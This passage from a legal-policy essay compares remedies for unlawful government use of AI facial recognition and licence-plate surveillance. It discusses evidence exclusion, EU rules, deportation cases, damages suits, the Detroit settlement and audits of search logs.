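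| Maine (2021) | Unlawful "facial surveillance data"; probably not a gun found through them | Before any public official or authority | None listed |
| Federal bill (2025) | Results of unlawful searches, and derived evidence | Same as the wiretap law | Attenuation abolished; inevitable discovery and good faith unclear |

Lieu's bill is also meant to ensure that defendants can use the clause. If police arrested someone after a face search, they would have to give that person the court order, the picture they searched, any edits to it and the ranked list of candidates. Anyone police unlawfully tried to identify could sue for at least $50,000 per violation. Agencies would have to log their searches and submit data to an outside auditor every year. If the audit found a violation, they would have to stop using the technology until they had corrected it.

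Prosecutors would report how many motions to suppress defendants had filed and how many had succeeded, which is the kind of information researchers lacked after *Mapp*. But only prosecutors who had requested a court order for a search would have to report, so the count would leave out the worst violations, in which detectives never sought an order.

### The European Union

The Supreme Court remarked in *Sanchez-Llamas* that other countries had universally rejected America's automatic exclusionary rule. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Since February 2025, Article 5 has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Police need advance approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they may begin without it if they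 apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, Article 5(3) requires them to stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs.

Lieu's bill has a similar emergency rule, with a 12-hour limit, but it also excludes the evidence. Article 5(3) does not mention evidence. Suppose police scan a railway station for a kidnapper, arrest a man after an alert and find a pistol on him, and a judge refuses approval the next morning. The police must delete the alert, but the deletion rule does not cover the pistol, which is neither data nor an output of the system. The rule also applies only after a refusal, so its wording does not cover police who never ask for approval, although EU data protection law separately requires them to erase personal data they processed unlawfully. Searches of recorded video, the usual kind in American cases, come under another article, which also requires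 deletion after a refusal but does not yet apply.

Whether a court may hear about the pistol depends mostly on national law, because the EU has no general code of criminal evidence. National rules differ widely. German judges usually weigh the seriousness of the breach against that of the crime, and Dutch judges can shorten the sentence instead of excluding the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, asks whether the trial as a whole was fair.

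EU law limits national rules on evidence in two ways. The rules must protect people against breaches of EU law at least as well as against similar breaches of national law, and they must not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about stored phone records, the EU's Court of Justice explained when the second limit requires exclusion. Judges must disregard unlawfully gathered evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it belongs to a technical field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a dominant influence on their findings.

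Like Chatrie, the Irish architect Graham Dwyer won the argument about surveillance but could not get the evidence excluded. A jury convicted him of murder in 2015, partly on phone location records that Irish law had required companies to keep. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his case that EU law forbids such blanket retention for fighting ordinary serious crime. Ireland's Supreme Court still upheld his conviction in 2024, ruling that the jury had been entitled to hear the evidence.

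A defendant identified by facial recognition would have trouble meeting the last part of the European test, which requires that the disputed evidence be likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. He may be unable to examine the software, and the judge may not understand it. But if police used the match only as a lead, the judge will base her findings on the evidence it led to, such as a pistol.

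## AI uses that never reach a criminal trial

In the illustrative figures used earlier, 700 of every 1,000 prohibited uses never led to a contested criminal case. For some agencies, the share is nearly 100%. By February 2026, US immigration agents had used a face-scanning phone app in the field 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. New York's detectives would need 14 years to request that many face searches at their 2018 rate. The immigration agents mostly want to deport people, which US law treats as a civil matter, and few of their arrests lead to prosecution.

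Some agencies use AI without planning to use the results in court. Cushing (2026), in *Border patrol*, relays a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' bank records and other data, then tell local police which drivers may be worth stopping, although nobody suspects those drivers of a specific crime. If the police search a car and find nothing, there is no evidence for a court to exclude.

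### Tax bills and parole

In 1968 Los Angeles police seized betting records from a suspected bookmaker, Max Janis, under a warrant that a judge later ruled invalid. One of the officers told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the arrest. An IRS officer estimated Janis's daily turnover from five days of the records, multiplied it by the 77 days police had investigated him, and billed him for gambling tax. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the IRS could rely on the records.

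The majority's argument did not depend on whether exclusion deters police. If the threat of losing a criminal case already deters them strongly, the threat of also losing a tax case adds little. If it doesn't deter them, there is no point in extending exclusion to tax cases. Either way, a federal tax case fell outside the officer's "zone of primary interest."

This assumes that police care mainly about convictions. Justice Stewart pointed out in dissent that police and tax officials regularly worked together, and the officer had testified that he would probably call the tax service about any major bookmaker he caught with a lot of cash. The majority did not decide what should happen when the agency that broke the rule brings the civil case itself. The one exception it noted is that courts exclude unlawfully seized evidence when the government tries to confiscate property used in a crime,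 because the confiscation is itself a punishment.

Governments can share AI results as easily as betting records. If a Maryland detective identified someone through a face search that state law forbids and sent the name to federal immigration agents, Maryland's exclusion clause would not keep the identification out of a deportation hearing, because the clause covers only state criminal and juvenile cases.

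Keith Scott had served ten years for murder when Pennsylvania released him on parole, on condition that he owned no weapons. Parole officers searched his mother's home and found five guns, a bow and three arrows. The state's courts held the search unlawful and excluded the weapons from his parole hearing, because the officers had known he was a parolee and could expect to use the evidence there. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by 5 votes to 4. Thomas (1998), in *Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole v. Scott*, reasoned that excluding evidence from criminal trials already deters police, and that parole officers supervise people and do not compete to catch criminals. Souter (1998), dissenting, replied that the majority had misunderstood parole hearings, which often replace a new trial and so may be the only place where the state ever uses the evidence. Scott went back to prison for three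 years without a new trial.

### Deportation hearings

The reasoning in *Janis* is hardest to apply to deportation, because the agency that makes the arrest also brings the case. In 1977 immigration agents watched workers arriving at a potato plant in Pasco, Washington, and questioned those who looked away or hid in a group. They detained 37 people, including Elias Sandoval-Sanchez, who admitted entering the country unlawfully. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed the arrest might have been unlawful but ruled 5 to 4 that his admission could still be used as evidence in the deportation case.

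The majority conceded that agents wanted evidence mainly for deportation hearings, but doubted that excluding it would change their behaviour. An average agent arrested almost 500 people a year. More than 97.5% of them agreed to leave without a hearing, which left about a dozen hearings per agent. If lawyers had challenged the arrest in a quarter of those hearings and won half the challenges, the agent would have lost one or two cases a year out of 500. In practice lawyers challenged far fewer arrests, and the immigration appeals board had counted fewer than fifty such challenges since 1952.

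The government also had to prove only who the person was and that he was not a citizen, and it could often do so from other records. The majority thought that excluding the evidence would let someone continue breaking the law, and compared this to leaving a hazardous waste dump leaking because inspectors had searched it unlawfully. Suppression hearings would also have slowed down immigration cases, since judges heard about six a day and the arresting officer usually sent a form instead of appearing.

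The arithmetic is a good argument about the individual agent but a weaker one about the agency, as Justice White argued in dissent. The majority had praised the immigration service for training its agents in search law, but the service had started that training when everyone assumed that courts could exclude evidence from deportation hearings. White thought the threat of exclusion had probably led to the training, which the majority now treated as a reason not to exclude evidence. He also noted that a person the government has deported is in no position to sue.

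### Egregious and widespread violations

Justice O'Connor's opinion said that the Court might reconsider if immigration officers were violating the Fourth Amendment widely, and that its ruling did not cover "egregious" violations that were fundamentally unfair. Only four justices supported that part of the opinion. In *The Exclusionary Rule in Civil-Removal Proceedings*, O'Brien (2014) counts eight justices who supported exclusion in at least some cases by adding the four dissenters, who wanted it even without widespread or egregious violations.

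The Court has not explained what "egregious" means, and appeals courts disagree. Suppose an agent stops a man at a bus stop only because he looks Hispanic, scans his face and learns that he has overstayed a visa. In New York, the man would have a strong case for excluding the evidence, because the Second Circuit has said that a violation based on race is egregious (Krishnamurthi, 2025, *Remedying Unconstitutional Immigration Enforcement*). He would also have a strong case on the West Coast, where the Ninth Circuit has favoured exclusion whenever a reasonable officer should have known that the conduct was unconstitutional. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, looks at all the circumstances and has said that suppression hearings in deportation cases should be very rare, so he would need strong evidence just to get a hearing.

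In July 2026 the Sixth Circuit avoided the question. A police officer had confronted a Guatemalan man after seeing him drop a cigarette butt, but the man said the officer stopped him because of his race. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *Perez-Hernandez v. Blanche* (2026), the judges assumed that a stop based solely on race would be egregious, but ruled that he had not offered enough evidence that the stop was illegal. Even the generous tests will be hard to meet, because an officer can nearly always cite some minor reason for a stop.

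Both openings concern unlawful stops and searches. An agent who photographs someone on the pavement without stopping her has probably not violated the Fourth Amendment as courts now read it, so neither opening would cover the scan. The Ninth Circuit (2019) has preserved another route, under which an egregious breach of the agency's own regulations can end a deportation case. That route is available only if the agency has regulations that cover the conduct. WIRED reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the immigration agencies, approved the face-scanning app after removing its department-wide limits on facial recognition.

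### Mobile Fortify

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and compare it with government photographs, many of them taken at borders and airports. If the app finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingers and search a fingerprint database. According to a Department of Homeland Security privacy document, people cannot refuse, agents may scan citizens, and the department keeps the pictures for 15 years even when they match nobody. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) reports that ICE officials have said that they treat a match as "definitive" and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it.

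The app has made at least one mistake on record. In Oregon, an officer photographed a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. The app returned only a "similar person," and the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that agents had come to her area using Elite, an app that maps people with some past contact with the immigration system, including naturalised citizens. One officer testified that Elite's leads were generally not accurate. At an apartment complex, agents picked licence plates at random and relayed them to a colleague, who looked up the owners.

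On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been making unlawful arrests in Oregon, because agents did not assess whether each person was likely to escape in the time it would take to get a warrant. He issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. M-J-M-A- won the injunction by suing rather than by asking an immigration judge to exclude the scan.

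No published ruling seems to have decided a motion to exclude a Mobile Fortify scan from immigration court. Few immigration judges' decisions are published, so some judges may have considered one. But a lawyer has little reason to file the motion, because the scan supplies a name, and the Supreme Court said in *Lopez-Mendoza* that a person's identity cannot be suppressed. Once agents have the name, they can look up the file that shows where the person was born. If the person already has a deportation order, the government may not need another hearing.

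Krishnamurthi, a law professor at the University of Maryland, illustrates the problem with the example of ICE officers stopping passengers at random at every metro entrance in Chicago. Even if a judge found the stops egregious and excluded all the evidence she could, the government would still know who the passengers were. If she ended a case for lack of evidence, the government could start another. Krishnamurthi therefore proposes that courts bar the deportation case altogether when officials commit wilful, widespread and egregious violations to identify people.

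This would take away what the agents wanted, which ordinary exclusion does not. But the *Lopez-Mendoza* majority refused to do it because it would let someone stay whom the law says must leave. The majority's worry about paperwork is less persuasive today. In 1984 it thought agents making mass arrests could not give a precise account of each one. Mobile Fortify records the picture and the place automatically, so a judge could now check at least when and where an agent scanned someone.

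### The ICE Out of Our Faces Act

Senator Ed Markey introduced the *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* in the U.S. Senate in February 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would forbid immigration officers to possess or use facial recognition and similar systems inside the United States, or to use information from anyone else's system. The ban would also cover contractors and local police who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE.

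If officers broke the ban, the federal government could not use what they learned as evidence in a criminal trial, civil case or administrative hearing, or rely on it in an investigation. That would reverse *Lopez-Mendoza* for face scans. It may also get around the rule on identity, because a name is information and Congress can require exclusion where judges have declined to.

But the clause, unlike the federal wiretap law, does not mention derived evidence. Suppose an agent scans a man unlawfully, arrests him and takes his fingerprints at the office, and the prints lead to his immigration file. The bill does not ban ordinary fingerprinting, so the government would argue that it obtained the file through the prints, and a judge would have to decide whether the unlawful scan still tainted it. Agents might also argue that photographing a finger from a few inches away, as Mobile Fortify allows,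 is not taking a print "from a distance" and so remains legal.

The clause also binds only the federal government, so a state prosecutor could still use a scan by a deputised sheriff. The bill requires agencies to delete their data within 30 days of its enactment, but sets no workable deadline for deleting data that officers collect unlawfully after that.

Representative Bennie Thompson's rival bill would instead restrict mobile facial recognition apps to ports of entry and make DHS remove them from its other systems, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. If agents did not have these apps, courts would have little evidence from them to exclude.

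### Detentions, watch lists and protests

Markey's clause covers investigations as well as hearings, but nobody rules on admissibility when an agent decides on the street whether to arrest someone. If the app matches a citizen to someone deportable, agents may hold her for six hours and then release her, so there would never be a hearing from which to exclude the match. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that agents in Minneapolis recorded citizens during a campaign that the city estimates led to 4,000 arrests. Agents do not know people's status when they first meet them, so they collect information from whoever is there.

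A scan can also do harm years later. WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS planned a single system to search faces and fingerprints across its agencies, partly for watch lists. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's screening. In July, three people who had observed immigration raids sued DHS, alleging that it had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership in its trusted traveller programmes, which speed approved people through the border (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). A judge could read Markey's clause to forbid using a scan to revoke membership, since that is an administrative decision, but the traveller would first have to find out why she had lost it.

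Excluding evidence is least useful against the fear of being identified. Just Futures Law cites reports that agents told protesters their faces would go into a database. Someone who skips the next protest for that reason has given up a constitutionally protected activity, and the government has gained no evidence against him. He would still stay away even if every scan were excluded from every hearing, because he fears being in the database.

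Excluding evidence is more promising in benefit decisions. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. If a law banned such a system and excluded its output from benefit hearings, the agency would lose its proof, not just a lead, and would have to prove the fraud some other way. Exclusion would do less for a new claimant whom software had wrongly rejected, because she usually has to show that she qualifies. It would do nothing for people who repaid the money without appealing.

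### Whether criminal cases are enough

Defenders of exclusion can answer that the state uses its most severe powers in criminal trials, so the threat of losing evidence there still protects people where they need it most. A false match that leads to a 20-year sentence is far worse than one that keeps somebody out of a faster airport queue. The threat may also affect searches that never lead to a trial, as Thomas assumed in *Scott*, because an officer who searches carefully in case there is a trial will often search carefully when there isn't one.

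This is fairly convincing for a city police department, where the same analysts use the same software for murders and for demonstrations. If the department fears losing murder cases and sets the software to require a warrant number, the analysts can't search for a demonstrator without one either.

The deterrence argument is much less convincing for an agency with few criminal cases to lose. Deportation can be graver than many criminal sentences, since a man who has lived in the United States for 20 years may lose his home, his job and daily life with his children. Yet he normally can't ask a judge to exclude unlawfully seized evidence, as a shoplifter facing a fine can. To influence ICE, exclusion would have to apply in immigration court and cover the file as well as the scan. Even then, if one in a hundred of the 100,000 scans led to a contested hearing and judges excluded the evidence in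 half of those, the agency would lose nothing in court over the other 99,500.

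## How damages, injunctions and audits compare

If ICE scans someone with an app and then lets him go, he has no evidence to suppress, but he might sue, or an inspector might find the scan in the app's records. In 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on remedies of this kind when it refused to exclude evidence after police had violated the Fourth Amendment.

Detroit police with a warrant to search Booker Hudson's home announced themselves, waited three to five seconds, and opened the unlocked door. They found cocaine in his pocket and a loaded gun in his chair. Officers normally have to give occupants a reasonable time to answer, and Michigan conceded that these officers had not. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Supreme Court still voted 5 to 4 to admit the evidence.

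Justice Scalia reasoned that the officers had a warrant and would have found the drugs and the gun anyway. He wrote that the waiting rule protects people from violence, broken doors and embarrassment, and has never protected an interest in hiding evidence. He also thought police had other reasons to obey the rule. Dollree Mapp had no realistic way to sue the officers who broke into her home in 1957, but by 2006 people could sue officers, cities and federal agents, and judges could order the losing side to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees. "As far as we know," Scalia wrote, "civil liability is an effective deterrent here." Police had also become more professional, and internal discipline could damage an officer's career.

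Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the majority had destroyed the strongest legal incentive to obey the rule. Scalia had cited a history of police reform by the criminologist Samuel Walker, who objected in the Los Angeles Times that his book credited the Court's own rulings with prompting those reforms. A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), pointed out that the majority's weighing of costs and benefits could apply to exclusion generally.

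*Hudson* is less useful to an agency that runs a forbidden face search. Scalia contrasted the short wait before police enter a home with searches that produce evidence police could not otherwise get, and a face search often produces such evidence. But if a statute required a second analyst to check every match and an agency skipped the check, prosecutors could cite *Hudson* against a defendant whom the software had identified correctly, because the rule protects people from mistaken arrest.

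### Who pays when police lose a lawsuit

Section 1983, a civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights, but not for breaching state law alone. A detective who runs a face search for a crime not on Maryland's list is not liable under section 1983 unless she also violated federal law.

Officials can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. That usually means a court had already ruled against an official in a similar case. Few such cases involve new technology, so the first victims to sue over it tend to lose, much as the first defendants do under the good-faith exception. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law, which leaves the next victim without a precedent. Cities cannot claim the immunity, but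 a victim who sues a city must show that its policy, custom or deliberate failure to train caused the violation.

Even when victims win, officers almost never pay. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) collected records from 44 of the largest American law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones, and found that governments had paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered. Her later article *How Governments Pay* puts the total at more than $735 million over six years, so officers together paid roughly $150,000.

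State and local rules give officials a good deal of discretion over which officers to cover, as Schwartz (2020) explains in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism All the Way Down*, so an officer cannot be certain that the government will pay. But an officer who knew the 99.98% figure would hardly worry. Damages therefore have to deter the government that pays, and the police may not feel the loss if the money comes from a city's general fund. Schwartz also argues that ending qualified immunity would not ruin state and local governments. A legislature could therefore rule out that defence in suits over breaches of an AI statute, at a cost governments could probably bear.

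Scalia's assumption about federal agents is now his weakest, because the right to sue them that Webster Bivens won in 1971 has nearly disappeared for new kinds of claim. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground. The Supreme Court would not let him sue the agent, partly because the Border Patrol had its own complaints procedure. People can still sue the United States itself for wrongs that state law recognises, such as false arrest. A judge hears these claims without a jury, and the agent pays nothing. Photographing someone on the pavement is probably not such a wrong, so someone ICE scanned and released would usually have no claim.

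Damages are even harder to recover for the millions of people whose photographs a face search compares. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 6,332 people as possible terrorists in its files but had not sent those files to anyone. The Supreme Court held that these people had suffered no concrete harm and could not recover damages in federal court. A government agency could argue that the people whose pictures its software examined and passed over suffered no concrete harm either.

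### Suing over a false match

People arrested because of a false facial recognition match have the strongest claims. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14 such arrests. A suit over such an arrest can still fail, as Porcha Woodruff's did.

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that a woman he had spent several hours with had helped an armed robber take his car. Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent a still from petrol station video to the department's facial recognition analysts. The software returned 73 candidates. One analyst chose Woodruff, a second reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked an arrest photograph of her, taken eight years earlier, from a lineup. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant.

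When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that police had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver told a superior, tried to reach prosecutors and spoke to the magistrate. Woodruff still spent the day in detention and went to hospital with contractions that evening. Prosecutors did not drop the charges until 7 March.

In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective, Oliver. The warrant application established probable cause, and Levy found that Oliver had not knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. Police records said Woodruff had a tattoo on her arm, which the woman in the video did not seem to have, but leaving that out of the application was at most careless.

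The ACLU had argued that the face search tainted the lineup by supplying a lookalike. Levy found the argument compelling but did not rule on it because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt it. She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, since nobody had cited a case in which a court warned officers against relying on facial recognition in this way. The city was no longer a defendant by then. Woodruff's lawyer said that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling and that he planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

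Detroit's lawyers had raised similar defences against Michael Oliver, another man the department had misidentified. They argued that an eyewitness's choice gave police probable cause, that the warrant was valid and that the detective was immune, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. These defences will probably weaken as courts rule on more cases. In November 2026, a Kentucky court in the same federal circuit as Detroit ruled that police may not arrest anyone on an uncorroborated match, so a victim in Detroit can now cite that ruling. It would not have saved Woodruff's claim, because the lineup gave police some corroboration.

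People continue to sue over AI facial recognition. A Florida man sued in June 2026 (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*), and in September a grandmother who had spent six months in jail sued for $10 million (The Korea Daily, *AI facial recognition*, 2026). A false match can also do serious harm before any suit begins. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent Jacksonville man who lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter for a time under a court order.

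Unlike exclusion, these suits help innocent people and do not depend on a criminal trial. But they discourage mistakes more than prohibited searches. Suppose one forbidden search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest that costs the city $300,000. That averages $300 a search, which gives the city a good reason to act, but it could reduce that cost by checking matches more carefully while still running forbidden searches. A correct match from a forbidden search usually leads to no suit. To discourage those searches, a statute would have to set a fixed sum for each violation, as Representative Lieu's bill does.

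### Williams v. City of Detroit

An injunction can change what an agency does next, but someone whom police wronged once may struggle to get one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), officers had choked a driver after stopping him for a traffic violation. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an injunction, because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. People have a better chance against a continuing practice, as when M-J-M-A- won her injunction against ICE's arrests in Oregon.

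Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested over the stolen watches, might have met the same obstacle. The city settled instead. It paid him $300,000, as reported in White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024), and agreed to rules that a federal judge can enforce until June 2028. Under the settlement in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024):

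- Detectives may request a face search only with a still picture, and only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
- They may not put someone in a photo lineup because of a match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup.
- Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup.
- If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where police used facial recognition, detectives must give them the search reports.
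- The department must log every search, report weekly to its civilian board, and audit the arrests that followed matches since 2017.

The lineup rules would have stopped the investigations of both Williams and Woodruff. The department's 2019 policy already required a second check of each match, treated matches as leads and made misuse punishable by dismissal. Police still arrested Woodruff more than three years later, after three people had approved the match, so the professional standards on which Scalia relied were not enough.

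Detroit police now use facial recognition software far less. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, the department ran 28 face searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The 2025 total was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. The department credits the rules it brought in under the settlement in August 2024, but searches had already fallen by then. At the 2023 pace, detectives would have run about 58 searches by August 2024, twice as many as they ran in the whole year.

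The decline therefore began earlier. In August 2023, days after Woodruff sued, the police chief announced new limits on lineups and admitted that including the person who looks most like the suspect could taint a lineup. Her suit failed in court, but it may have changed the department more than the suit that succeeded. Publicity may have mattered more than money, because $300,000 is about an eighth of the $2.4 million the department says it spent on the software.

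It is harder to tell whether the department obeys the new rules. A spokesperson said the department had finished the audit but could not immediately provide the findings. The department does not know how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction. Detectives can also ask the state police to run searches for them. Detroit says its reports include those searches, but when BridgeDetroit tried to check, the state police quoted it $1,000 for the records.

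The settlement also requires the department to keep its search records for at least one year. Auditors could examine six years of old cases only because the department had kept a log since February 2017. If it now keeps records for just the required year, nobody will be able to repeat that audit.

### Reading the search logs

An auditor who has a log can find a prohibited use even if nobody was charged and the victim never knew. The best-documented example involves Flock Safety, a company whose licence-plate cameras form a network that police across the United States can search. Officers must type a reason for each search. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of search logs that police in Danville, Illinois, had released under public records law. The site found more than 4,000 searches by police around the country that appeared to be for immigration enforcement. For some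 of them, officers had entered the reason as "ICE".

Illinois forbids its police to share licence plate data for that purpose. The state official responsible for enforcing the rule ordered an audit, which found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock suspended its federal pilot programmes, and the city of Evanston cancelled its contract. This happened within four months, without any defendant having to file a motion. But the audit depended on officers typing their real reasons, and an officer who has read about the case can type "investigation" instead.

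Logs also record officers who search for personal reasons, and excluding evidence could not have helped the women in two alleged cases. Morales (2026), in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, reports that Kentucky authorities accused an officer of using the cameras to track a former girlfriend more than 2,000 times. *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (ABC News, 2026) reports that police arrested a North Carolina officer the same month for allegedly tracking her boyfriend's ex-wife.

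The Kentucky figure presumably comes from the system's own records, which makes it good evidence but also embarrassing, because 2,000 searches would take more than a year at five a day. Checking a random 1% of searches against real case numbers would have turned up about 20 of his. The same check would have only a 1% chance of catching a single forbidden search, which is no better than the 1.5% chance of suppression in the earlier example. Requiring a case or warrant number works much better, because the software checks every search.

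In August 2026, Flock announced changes to its platform in response to documented abuses by police (Stoddard, 2026, *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash*). A vendor can therefore respond to public anger without its customers first losing in court, but customers still choose whether to read the audit results.

### Discipline, suspension and funding

Discipline punishes the person who ran the search, which exclusion seldom does. It works best against officers who misuse a system for personal ends such as stalking, because the department gains nothing from the misuse. Even then, outcomes vary. Carscoops' *Cop Shared Flock Data With Woman's Alleged Abuser, But Won't Face Charges* (2026) reports a case that was never prosecuted. A supervisor has less reason to punish a detective who broke the rules to catch a robber. Detroit treats every breach of its facial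 recognition policy as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. That may be too severe to work, because a captain who would reprimand an officer for skipping a form may overlook the breach if the penalty is dismissal.

Suspending a tool hurts the whole agency and can happen quickly. In April 2025 the New Orleans police superintendent stopped live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network while the department checked whether they complied with a city ordinance. The Washington Post, which had been investigating the alerts, reported that they had contributed to dozens of arrests. The ordinance also required police to report their use of facial recognition to the city council, but the department had left these arrests out of its reports. Reporting duties and audits can miss a search system that the agency does not own.

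Cutting off money has the same weakness. Detroit's police say they have spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, yet they ran about 100 searches the following year. A legislature could threaten to cut an agency's general funding instead, but officials would be reluctant to follow through because the cut would hurt residents who need the police.

The table compares these remedies on the five conditions that exclusion has to meet.

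| Remedy | Needs a criminal case? | Who must learn of the use | Who finds the breach | What can defeat it | Who feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Yes, a contested one | Defendant | Trial judge | Good faith, attenuation and other exceptions | Prosecutor; the agency if someone tells it |
| Damages | No, but usually an arrest | Victim | Judge or jury | Qualified immunity, a valid warrant, limits on suing federal agents | Usually the government's budget |
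| Injunction or settlement | No | At least one victim | Judge, or nobody if the agency settles | No proof of future harm; expiry | Commanders |
| Audit | No | Auditor | Auditor | False reasons, deleted logs, outside systems | Whoever must answer the findings |
| Discipline | No | Supervisor | Supervisor | Reluctance to punish useful rule-breaking | Officer |
| Suspension or loss of funds | No | Agency head, council or vendor | The same | Access through another agency | The whole agency |
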